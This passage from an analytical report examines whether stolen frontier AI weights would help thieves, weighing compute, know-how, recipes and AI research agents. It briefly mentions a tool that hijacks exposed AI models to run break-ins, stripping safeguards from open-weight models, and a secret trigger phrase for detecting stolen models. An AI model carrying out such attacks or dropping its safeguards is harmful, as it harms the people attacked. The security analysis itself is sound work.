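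| Beam 1.0 | Weights and a detailed report | 501 billion | 23 billion | 18 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL | Weights, code and much of the data | 120 billion | 12 billion | 14 |

The gap to the best closed model is probably wider, because Artificial Analysis' *Comparison of Models* ranks Claude Fable 5.2 first, ahead of every OpenAI model.

Size explains part of the difference in scores. Kimi K3.1 Pro uses 4.5 times as many weights per token as K2 Horizon, so each training token takes about 4.5 times the computation. MBZUAI's announcement doesn't give the total training computation for K2 Horizon, and OpenAI doesn't publish it for GPT-6 Astra. But DeepSeek's model uses fewer weights per token than K2 Horizon and scores 15 points higher, so computation per token can't be the whole explanation. The rest could come from more training tokens, better data or better post-training.

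Fully open models may also look better on easier tests. In late October, before Artificial Analysis revised its index, its *Análisis de inteligencia, rendimiento y precio de K2 Horizon 375B A23B* scored the model at 31. The model scored 18 on the revised index, a larger drop than Meta's closed Muse Wonder had between October and November. The two October scores may come from slightly different versions of the index, so this is a hint at most.

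IFM's own comparison is more flattering. IFM's *K2-Horizon-375B-A23B-FP8* describes the model as "competitive with closed frontier models", but the closed models in its table are GPT-5.6 Luna, GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. The table omits Anthropic's stronger Claude Fable 5, which had been out for nearly three months. On a test of research-level physics, K2 Horizon scored 8.6%, against 20.9% for the open-weight GLM-5.2 and 22.9% for GPT-5.6 Terra.

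K2 Horizon may not have been fully open by then, either. IFM announced that it had released every model with its data and code, but the day after the launch the description of the largest model still said that the data, code and intermediate checkpoints "will be released". In mid-November, Artificial Analysis's fifteen most open models included K2-V2 but not K2 Horizon. If K2 Horizon doesn't count, the best score in the table for a model with much of its data public is Nvidia's 14.

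### The case that recipes have made know-how cheap

At equal size the gap is much smaller. The Decoder compared the 32-billion-weight Olmo 3 reasoning model with Alibaba's Qwen3 32B, released about seven months earlier. Olmo 3 scored slightly higher on the MATH test (96.1% to 95.4%), lower on AIME 2024 (76.8% to 80.8%), and nine points lower on advanced science questions. So a non-profit that published everything came fairly close to one of the strongest open-weight developers.

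Fully open developers can also match some well-funded companies. Mint's *The race to build an American alternative to cheap AI from China* reports that Reflection AI had raised more than $2 billion before it released its first model, Beam. Beam has the same score as K2 Horizon and uses the same number of weights per token. Mint also reports that Arcee AI, a little-known start-up, spent much of its remaining cash on a 33-day pre-training run and produced a usable open-weight model with far less money than the big labs have.

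Techniques spread within months too, as Huawei's use of DeepSeek-V3's design and other teams' versions of Moonshot's QK-Clip show.

K2 Horizon also comes with smaller versions, which a holder of stolen weights would lack. Its six sizes share a core architecture and training method, so an outsider could test a new idea at the small sizes and compare the results with IFM's. Comparisons across sizes are imperfect because some of the models are mixtures of experts and others aren't. The models would also provide a baseline for IFM's recipe, not the stolen model's.

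### What the publications leave out

The people who write these guides don't think reading them is enough. Hugging Face's guide opens with the complaint that published reports show only what worked. Tunstall, one of the guide's authors, goes further in the lecture *The Secrets to Training World-Class LLMs*, saying that most of the decisions that mattered never reach the final paper. Both statements come from a team with a guide to promote, but the missing details that slowed the DAPO team's work on R1 support them.

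Publication also comes late. The guide appeared nearly four months after SmolLM3's release. The best public account of trouble in a frontier-scale run, which describes a PyTorch bug in GPT-4.5's training, comes from a recorded conversation with no accompanying paper.

The runs with the fullest records are small. At six operations per weight per token, SmolLM3 took about 2 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations, and the 32-billion-weight models Olmo 3, from Ai2, and Marin took about 10<sup>24</sup> each. Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra, with 55 billion weights in use per token and 20 trillion training tokens, took about 6.6 × 10<sup>24</sup>. Llama 3.1 405B took 3.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> in 2024, more than thirty times as much as Olmo 3 or Marin. Following either of those two recipes exactly would teach little about failures that appear only on tens of thousands of chips. Meta's paper on its 100,000-GPU cluster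 partly explains how to keep a run going at that scale, but not how to choose the data or design for a model that size.

Even a published fix doesn't help a team that sees no reason to use it, as happened with Marin and QK-Norm.

These objections apply less to a team that wants a good model of 30 billion weights than to one that wants the next frontier model. Nearly all the know-how for the smaller model has been published, and what the team still needs is mostly practice.

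### Are labs publishing more or less?

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), from Stanford, scored companies on 100 indicators of how much they disclose. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Training data and training compute were among the subjects companies disclosed least about.

The fall overstates the change. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) explains that the researchers changed the indicators, made several stricter, and scored Alibaba, DeepSeek, xAI and Midjourney for the first time. Many indicators also have nothing to do with training, such as how people use a model after its release.

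Individual cases do suggest a decline in transparency, though. According to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the decline*, Meta published no technical report for Llama 4, after a very long one for Llama 3, and Google was late with its report on Gemini 2.5. AI21 Labs became more transparent, rising from second-last place in 2023.

There is less evidence for 2026. Tech.eu's *Open AI closes the gap as Europe bets on sovereignty and infrastructure* (2026) summarises a September report in which Mozilla examined 16 notable open releases. None came with the complete data recipe that the Open Source Initiative requires of an open source model. There is no earlier equivalent of Mozilla's count, so it can't show a trend.

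Nvidia seems to have become more open. At the end of 2025 Artificial Analysis (2025) gave its Nemotron Nano 9B v2 an openness score of 67, and by November 2026 Nemotron 3.5 Super VL had 83. Reflection AI's 2026 account of its scaling ladder describes how the lab compares ideas in more detail than most earlier reports do. Nvidia sells the chips that other developers train on, and Reflection AI is trying to win customers from Chinese open-weight models, so both gain from publishing in ways the leading closed labs don't. OpenAI's o3 has an openness score of 6, or one point out of 18.

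## Can AI coding assistants supply the missing know-how?

Besides using papers and guides, a newcomer with plenty of chips can buy access to good coding agents, which run programs, read the errors and try again for hours. How well they can replace experienced staff depends on the task, because writing training code, running experiments, working out why a run is failing and deciding what to try next call for different abilities. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) divides the work into over sixty tasks, including watching runs for trouble and keeping large clusters healthy. Its researchers rated how far AI automates each task on a scale from 0 (no use) to 5 (little or no human involvement), relying only on their own judgement.

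Most of the measurements come from the companies that sell the assistants. The table uses Anthropic's own figures to show how its Claude models have changed. The share of work that Claude "leads" comes from a September 2026 post that Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* summarises, and the other figures come from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026).

| Job | Measure | Earlier | Later |
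|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code | Share of merged code that Claude wrote | A few percent, before February 2025 | Over 80%, May 2026 |
| Writing code | Success on the most open-ended tasks | 26%, late 2025 | 76%, May 2026 |
| Running experiments | Speed-up of a small training program | 3 times, May 2025 | 52 times, April 2026 |
| Deciding what to try | Better next step than a researcher's poor one | 51%, November 2025 | 64%, April 2026 |
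| All AI research | Share of work that Claude "leads" | Under 1%, February 2026 | 26%, August 2026 |

### Writing the code

In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code a day into the company's shared programs as in 2024, but Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with AI as without it. Anthropic thinks the real figure was somewhat lower. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed an earlier staff survey used in an Anthropic risk report and concluded that it gave little evidence about the level of risk. METR objected to the survey's sample size and framing, and its own research had shown how hard it is to get accurate answers to such questions.

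Faster coding also speeds up a whole project less than one might expect. If a share *p* of the work becomes *s* times faster and the rest stays the same, the project becomes

$$S = \frac{1}{(1-p) + p/s}$$

times faster. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. Suppose engineers spend half their time writing code and assistants make that part eight times faster. The project then goes 1.8 times faster, and even instant coding would only double its speed. Anthropic has already met the problem, because its engineers can't review code as fast as Claude writes it.

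A newcomer can download a lot of training software, so coding assistants would probably help most where nothing ready-made fits. An agent could help adapt an open reinforcement learning library to a new model, or reimplement something like ByteDance's 20,000-line restart controller from its published description. The newcomer would still need 10,000 chips to show that the code works at that scale.

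### Running experiments

Anthropic gives each new Claude model a program that trains a small AI model, and asks for the fastest version that still passes the same correctness checks. Claude rewrites the program, times it and repeats. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make the program four times as fast, while Claude Mythos Preview made it 52 times as fast on average. The result depends heavily on how slow the program was at the start, and Anthropic warns against reading it as a real-world training speed-up. Meta's Llama 3 run already used about 40% of its chips' peak speed, so better software could have sped up the same calculation by at most 2.5 times.

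Anthropic also gave a group of agents an open problem in AI safety, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The agents had to close the gap between how well the weak supervisor does alone and how well the strong model does when trained on correct answers. Two researchers had closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 combined hours, using about $18,000 of compute. People had chosen the problem and the scoring. The agents' method did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

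Outsiders have built similar tests, and *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) lists several. In PostTrainBench, agents have a fixed time to post-train small language models, and a program scores the models on question-answering tests. In MLS-Bench, agents try to improve existing machine-learning methods, and the benchmark compares their results with those of human experts. Prime Intellect ran agents in a large automated search for faster ways to train a model of about GPT-2's ability, and reported that the agents beat the human baseline.

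Agents do well at such tasks because a program can score every attempt. The same is true of the small runs at the bottom of a scaling ladder, which take little compute and have losses that are easy to compare. Each run near the top takes so much compute that neither an agent nor a person can try hundreds of variations.

In September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern". OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines this as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The claim rests on the company's own measurements. They also show that, over the previous six months, people had to step in at least once in more than half of the agents' successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

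In July, OpenAI advertised that its GPT-5.6 Sol model had helped post-train a smaller one and saved researchers several weeks. Kirgis and colleagues point out that OpenAI left this out of its 81-page system card, the document that describes a new model and its tests.

### Finding out why a run is failing

Anthropic describes how a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the cluster and little more than some text about the problem. Claude tested one setting at a time until it found an obscure debugging flag that triggered the crash, then reproduced the fault and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours, and Anthropic estimates that the same work would have taken a person two to three days.

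That crash was frequent and obvious, so every test had a clear result. The PyTorch bug in GPT-4.5's run rarely appeared, and the Numbat run never crashed at all, so an agent would have had much less evidence to work with.

OpenAI has indirect evidence that agents are good at troubleshooting. Several of its teams used to hold office hours to help researchers with failing experiments. Attendance fell in 2026, one team stopped holding them, and researchers now post less in one of the company's main channels for technical help. Office hours pass on know-how in person, much as visits between laboratories did for the laser builders, so agents seem to be replacing some of that contact. But OpenAI's agents presumably work with the company's own code and logs, and a newcomer's agents would have no such history.

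The case studies by Kirgis and colleagues include a small example from outside the labs. Four rented GPU machines kept crashing because of a missing system directory, and the agent found and fixed the problem. Nine of the eleven colleagues who answered a question about this beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't resolve.

### Deciding what to try

Kirgis and colleagues mainly wanted to test research judgement. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about how to detect that the data a model receives has drifted away from its training data. An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each question for six days, with $3,000 of model use and some GPU time. The researchers who wrote the original papers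 graded the agents' papers on the conference's 1-to-6 scale. They gave one a 2 and the other a 1, and rejected both.

The agents did all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, and started from ideas close to the researchers' initial ones. But they dropped the most ambitious ideas after tests on small or hand-picked data. One agent had planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. A team makes the same mistake when it stops a scaling ladder too early.

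The agents also had access to AI reviewers, which raised many of the objections that the human experts later made. Over about fifteen rounds of revision, the agents' own review never recommended acceptance. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of redesigning the experiments.

Two papers are a tiny sample. The graders knew that an AI had written the text, and each had already answered the question in their own way. However, when one experiment was repeated with GPT-5.6 Sol, the model failed in nearly all the same ways. Both Anthropic and OpenAI have since released stronger models.

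Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how much of frontier development depends on open-ended research. Anthropic argues that little of it does. It says that ideas as important as the transformer come years apart, and that in between, developers scale something up, see what breaks, fix it and try again. Marin's 32-billion-weight run went much like that, but its team decided to change the model's design, and no program could have scored that decision in advance.

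Anthropic has tested its models on decisions of about this size. It collected 129 moments in which one of its researchers, working with Claude on a problem such as a crashing run, took a step that sent the work off course. Each model saw only the work up to that point and proposed a next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session turned out, then chose between the model's proposal and the researcher's step. It chose Mythos Preview's proposal in 64% of cases. In a separate set of 127 moments when the researcher's step had been strong, it chose the models' proposals only about 20% of the time.

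Together the two results suggest who would benefit from the advice. If a share *q* of somebody's steps are poor ones, and the 20% also holds for Mythos Preview, the model has the better suggestion more than half the time when

$$0.64\,q + 0.20\,(1-q) > 0.5$$

which requires *q* to be above 0.68. A beginner might choose badly that often, but an experienced researcher probably doesn't. The beginner would still have to recognise when to ignore the model.

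The 26% of research that Claude "leads" doesn't settle how good its judgement is, because a person still supervises and corrects that work. "Leads" is a rating of 4 on Epoch AI's scale, which means that AI completes most of a task from a general request under this supervision. Anthropic calculated the share from Slack messages and other internal records, and by its count Claude had not reached 5 in any area. OpenAI reports that high-level planning is still a minimal part of what its researchers' agents produce.

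### Can a language model write down what experts can't say?

If judgement is tacit, an assistant might still acquire it by studying what experts do. *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (Cho, Funk and colleagues, 2026) tested this in mathematics tutoring. The researchers had 700 conversations in which a child had just made a mistake, each with one reply from a novice tutor and one from an expert. GPT-4o read examples and wrote out the steps that the experts seemed to follow. The researchers gave these steps to about 90 people who had never tutored mathematics, and gave another group of about 90 a method that expert tutors had described in interviews. Both groups then wrote their own replies, and the group with GPT-4o's steps came closer to the experts' scores.

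GPT-4o also scored the replies, although experienced tutors rated a sample as a check. The benefit came from letting the model read the conversations. In AI training, the equivalent would be a record of what engineers did at each point in a run and what happened next. The leading labs have many such records in their logs, chat channels and experiment databases, while outsiders have a few, such as Marin's retrospective and the OPT logbook. Tutoring is also an easier subject, because a reader can judge a reply of one or two sentences at once, while a change to a training run may take weeks to show its effect.

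An assistant can also ask people questions. Zuin, Mastelini and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Large Language Models for Tacit Knowledge Discovery in Organizational Contexts*, had an agent question the staff of imaginary companies about a table of data and follow their suggestions about whom to ask next. It pieced together a complete description in 94.9% of 864 simulations. But language models played the staff, and they could put everything they knew into words. Collins would call this relational knowledge. Real engineers might not notice what matters, and a competitor's engineers would have good reason not to answer.

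Collins's collective knowledge, which depends on taking part in a community, is the hardest kind to obtain from AI coding assistants. In *Where Polanyi Meets Galois*, Chuma, Otsuka and colleagues (2026) compare Collins's three kinds of knowledge with the workings of a computer memory they designed. They find counterparts for relational and somatic knowledge but not for collective knowledge. Their comparison is an interpretation, not an experiment, and two of them work for the company that sells the memory.

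Research communities set the standard for a publishable paper, which may be part of the reason the agents in the NeurIPS experiment misjudged it. Loss on held-out text doesn't depend on anyone's opinion, so an agent could in principle learn to lower it by trial and error. Post-training is somewhere in between, because people have to decide what a good answer looks like.

### Who gains more?

The tutoring experiment and Anthropic's comparison of next steps both suggest that newcomers have more to gain from each piece of advice. They can also afford the assistants. In August 2026 the median OpenAI researcher used more than $600 of model output a day at public prices, or about $150,000 over 250 working days. At that rate, model output for fifty engineers would cost about $7.5 million a year, compared with roughly $53 million to rent the chips for Llama 3.1 405B's pre-training. Someone with a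 frontier model's weights could run the assistants on their own chips.

A team may learn less when agents do the work, though. Chuma and colleagues cite a study in which developers who learned a new programming library with AI help understood it less well than those who learned it without. A newcomer could end up with a working model but nobody who can explain why the run succeeded, which would leave the team poorly prepared to train the next one.

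The leading labs also get the best assistants first. Anthropic's staff were using Mythos Preview before the company released it, and by August about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on the company's most-used internal platform. Anthropic's employees now have far more ideas than they can pursue. OpenAI expects compute to matter more as agents remove other bottlenecks. If so, agents will let a newcomer match an older model with fewer experienced people, but they will most help the companies that have the most chips for testing ideas.

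## Is know-how, compute or the recipe the main barrier for someone who holds the weights?

AI assistants are probably most useful to the companies with the most chips, which suggests that compute is a bigger barrier than know-how. Researchers who have compared the barriers disagree with one another, and some rank the recipe above both. This is partly because they have different holders of the weights in mind, and a criminal group would face different obstacles from a rival lab.

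### Stealing a method instead of a model

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues at RAND focus on what they call algorithmic insights, the techniques, methods and design know-how that make AI systems better. The term covers the recipe and much of the know-how behind it, but not compute, raw data or weights. Someone who steals weights can use the model at once without doing any research. Stealing an insight doesn't provide a model, but the thief can apply the insight to every model they train afterwards, and so gains what the researchers call "the capacity to build frontier AI".

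Their example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. Anyone who learned the technique before it was published could have made every language model they trained much more usable.

They add that a stolen training recipe is valuable only to someone with enough compute, data and engineering talent to carry it out. A thief without these could still sell the recipe, or use part of it to fix one weakness in the model.

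They describe an insight by six properties. Complexity, access, medium and observability affect how easily it leaks, while transferability and shelf life affect how much it is worth to a thief:

- Complexity: a few lines of pseudocode are easier to copy than a training pipeline.
- Access: the more employees need an insight for their work, the more of them can leak it.
- Medium: an insight may exist in code, slides or somebody's memory, and each calls for a different kind of theft.
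- Observability: outsiders could see that OpenAI had built a reasoning model, but a small training trick may leave no visible sign.
- Transferability: some insights work on many models and chips, others on only a few.
- Shelf life: an insight loses its value when a better method replaces it or somebody else discovers it.

Some of the most valuable insights are also the easiest to leak. The attention mechanism behind the transformer, for example, is simple enough to explain in a phone call. Large amounts of code can leak too. In March 2026, Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune that Anthropic had accidentally exposed about 500,000 lines of source code for Claude Code, its programming tool, though this was not the company's training software.

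The RAND framework draws on a literature review and the judgement of twenty experts. It does not measure what any particular theft would be worth, but it cites two rates of progress. Each year, better methods have cut the compute needed for a given performance to about a third, while the compute used to train frontier models has grown about fivefold. By those figures, methods and compute both matter a great deal, and compute has contributed somewhat more.

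### Compute as the limit

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, described the idea behind the compute view at the Council on Foreign Relations, saying that relatively simple algorithms get better at all kinds of cognitive tasks when given more computation and data.

Epoch AI argues that a new method narrows the gap between two labs only if the lab with less compute benefits more. If both become three times as efficient, a tenfold difference in compute remains tenfold. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations to train, and guesses that OpenAI's o1 took ten times as many. A follower can evidently save a lot of compute by copying, but the leader can then use the more efficient method with more chips.

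People who hold this view also think know-how spreads quickly. Epoch AI has heard, only by word of mouth, that Anthropic reproduced a reasoning model about two weeks after OpenAI announced o1. Willison (2025) quotes Lambert as saying that some Chinese companies began building their own large models only after DeepSeek's success, and that many came close to the best open models in just six months. Lambert visited most of the leading Chinese labs in 2026 and reports in Interconnects' *Notes from inside China's AI labs* that students made up a large share of the core contributors, and that a shortage of Nvidia chips was holding everyone back. The students worked alongside experienced colleagues, so this doesn't show that beginners could manage alone.

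Lin Junyang, the technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen team, thinks American labs have ten to a hundred times as much compute as Chinese ones, according to eWeek's *China's AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US*.

Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* argues that if compute decided everything, the American lead should have grown as the United States tightened its controls on chip exports. Instead, it shrank from 12–14 months to two or three. But two to three months is at the low end of published estimates, and the controls did not cut Chinese developers off from American chips. Blablová and Rahman, in *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, find that Alibaba, ByteDance, Baidu and DeepSeek still rely mainly on Nvidia chips.

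*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) points out that a shortage of chips may also slow work on the recipe.

### Teams as the lasting advantage

Lambert also gives some support to the view that teams matter most. He describes model-building as "meticulous work across the entire stack", in which a lab has to shelve some brilliant people's ideas for the sake of the whole model. He thinks Chinese labs do this well because their researchers put less effort into promoting their own work. Someone who steals the weights doesn't gain this way of working. But Lambert uses it to help explain why these labs catch up so fast, so it is weak evidence that know-how protects the leaders.

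*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) gives a better reason why an advantage might last. Its main model assumes that better methods benefit every developer, but the paper allows that some may not spread because they suit only one company's combination of models, hardware and agent software. A rival that learned such a method might gain little from it.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a paper on agreements to slow AI development, has a formula that helps to compare these views. If *F* is the leader's level and *F<sub>B</sub>* the follower's, the follower advances at a speed of

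$$\dot F_B = \underbrace{a_B\,e^{\gamma_B t}\,\frac{\phi(F_B)}{\phi(0)}}_{\text{own research}} + \underbrace{\delta\,\max(F - F_B,\,0)}_{\text{ideas from the leader}}$$

γ<sub>B</sub> represents how the follower's own research speeds up as its compute grows, and φ represents how that research depends on how advanced its AI already is. The constant δ sets how fast the leader's knowledge spreads.

Suppose, to keep it simple, that the leader advances by *v* points a year and the follower's own research would add *r*. The gap then settles where the spread of ideas makes up the difference:

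$$G = \frac{v - r}{\delta}$$

With *v* = 15, a follower with weak research (*r* = 5) and quick copying (δ = 1.25) stays 8 points behind, as does one with strong research (*r* = 11) and slow copying (δ = 0.5). The steady gap between followers and leaders therefore can't show whether compute or know-how is holding the followers back.

Having the leader's weights probably raises δ a little, since the holder can train on the model's answers without limit. Having the weights raises *r* only if the model can speed up research.

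### A model that does the research

Banerjee thinks stolen weights would help somebody overtake the leaders mainly if the model is unreleased and speeds up AI research significantly. For example, if OpenAI were using a future GPT-8 internally and it made research five times as fast, a thief could use it to get the same speedup. Otherwise, he suspects, the model may not be worth stealing for research. Once a company releases a model, other labs can usually pay to use it.

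Delaney and Acharya (2025) similarly argue in *The Hidden AI Frontier* that major models spend months inside a company before release, so a country that wants to move from fast follower to leader would have to steal one during that time. They expect companies to keep their best research models private for longer as these models become more useful.

Banerjee also mentions that the weights could contain the recipe if a company trains a model on its internal documents. A thief might then learn the company's secrets by asking the model. A reader of his post doubted that current models have seen such material, but the idea isn't far-fetched, since Google's engineers use an internal coding assistant trained on the company's own data, according to Delaney and Acharya.

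A thief would probably not get the full fivefold gain, because it depends on the lab as well as the model. Suppose the thief's researchers spend 60% of their time waiting for experiments because they have few chips. By Amdahl's law, making the other 40% five times as fast makes their research overall only about 1.5 times as fast. At a lab that spends only 20% of its time waiting, the same model would make research about 2.8 times as fast. The agents also need chips to run on, which leaves fewer for experiments.

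*AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports that compute came up as a possible limit in 11 interviews and data in five. One participant expected human time to stop being a constraint once models passed a certain level. If so, AI would remove the shortage of skilled people before the shortage of chips.

### How quickly stolen weights lose their edge

A holder who can't train a successor has a model that stays the same while others improve. The best score on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index has been rising by about 14 to 15 points a year, and the best open model has recently been about 8 points behind. At 14.5 points a year, open models take 8 ÷ 14.5 of a year, or 6.6 months, to reach the score of a newly released closed model. Stealing the model before its release adds to that time, and stealing it afterwards takes time away:

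| When the thief gets the model | Lead over the best open model | Time until an open model matches it |
|---|---|---|
| Four months before release | 12.8 points | 10.6 months |
| On the day of release | 8 points | 6.6 months |
| Four months after release | 3.2 points | 2.6 months |

Epoch AI's more generous method puts open models four months behind, which would make the times eight months, four months and zero. A model stolen on release day would, after a year, be 14.5 points behind the frontier and 6.5 points behind a model that anyone can download.

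This assumes that progress is steady and that the holder does not modify the model. Further post-training would extend the lead, and some of it can be done on a small cluster. The lead also varies by subject.

The money saved by stealing the weights shrinks over time too. The RAND researchers report that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved every eight months from 2012 to 2023. If that trend continues, a pre-training run that costs $53 million today would cost about $19 million a year from now for anyone who knows the newer methods.

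Sella Nevo, one of the RAND researchers, said in an earlier interview, *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*, that theft might put an attacker years ahead of where it would otherwise have been. That now looks too long for most attackers, because free models are only months behind. But he was more worried about misuse, where losing the lead matters much less. A model that can help somebody do something terrible can still do so after its developer has released a better one.

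### Three holders

#### A criminal group

A criminal group needs to run the model but has little reason to train a successor, so the barriers to training hardly affect it. One server with eight H100s, enough for the compressed version of Llama 3.1 405B, costs about $11,500 a month at $2 per chip-hour. A model as large as Kimi K3.1 Pro would need at least five such servers, or about $58,000 a month.

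Some criminals avoid even that expense. Help Net Security's *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims' expense* (2026) describes a tool that searches the internet for unprotected models and uses them to plan and carry out break-ins, while the models' owners pay for the computing.

Criminals also have a free alternative in open-weight models. Users can strip the safeguards from these models and run them on their own hardware, as CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* explains. A stolen frontier model would put a criminal group a few months ahead of what open-weight models can do. If the group wanted to train its own model, it would run out of money for compute before a lack of know-how became the problem.

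#### A state with few chips

Compute is the main barrier for a state with few chips. At the speed per chip that Meta achieved, a state with 2,048 H100s would need about 18 months for a training run the size of Llama 3.1 405B's. In that time, the best models would gain roughly 21 points on the index.

A better recipe can make up for much of this, as DeepSeek showed by pre-training V3 on the same number of chips in under two months. Stolen methods are therefore probably more useful to this holder than stolen weights, if it has engineers who can use them. They would help it build a good model cheaply, but a lab with twenty times the chips could use the same methods to build a better one.

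A state is also more likely than a criminal group to steal the weights. Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers* cites a Financial Times report from December 2026 that both companies are at or just below level 3 on RAND's five-level security scale. Level 3 should stop criminal groups and disgruntled employees, but stopping the leading state hackers takes level 4 or 5. Reuters could not verify the report.

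#### A rival lab with chips and staff

A rival lab with enough chips and experienced people mainly lacks the leader's unpublished recipe, most of which is not in the weights. This barrier may not last long, judging by how quickly other labs followed o1 without having its weights.

Using stolen weights openly would also be risky. Banerjee notes that a developer could train a model to respond in a particular way to a secret phrase, then enter the phrase in a rival's service to check whether it was running the stolen model. A rival that had only heard about a training method would be much harder to catch.

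Know-how would be the main barrier for a holder with plenty of chips but no experienced staff, such as a rich state that had just built its first large cluster. The stolen model could advise the holder's staff, but they would still have to learn when to trust the advice.
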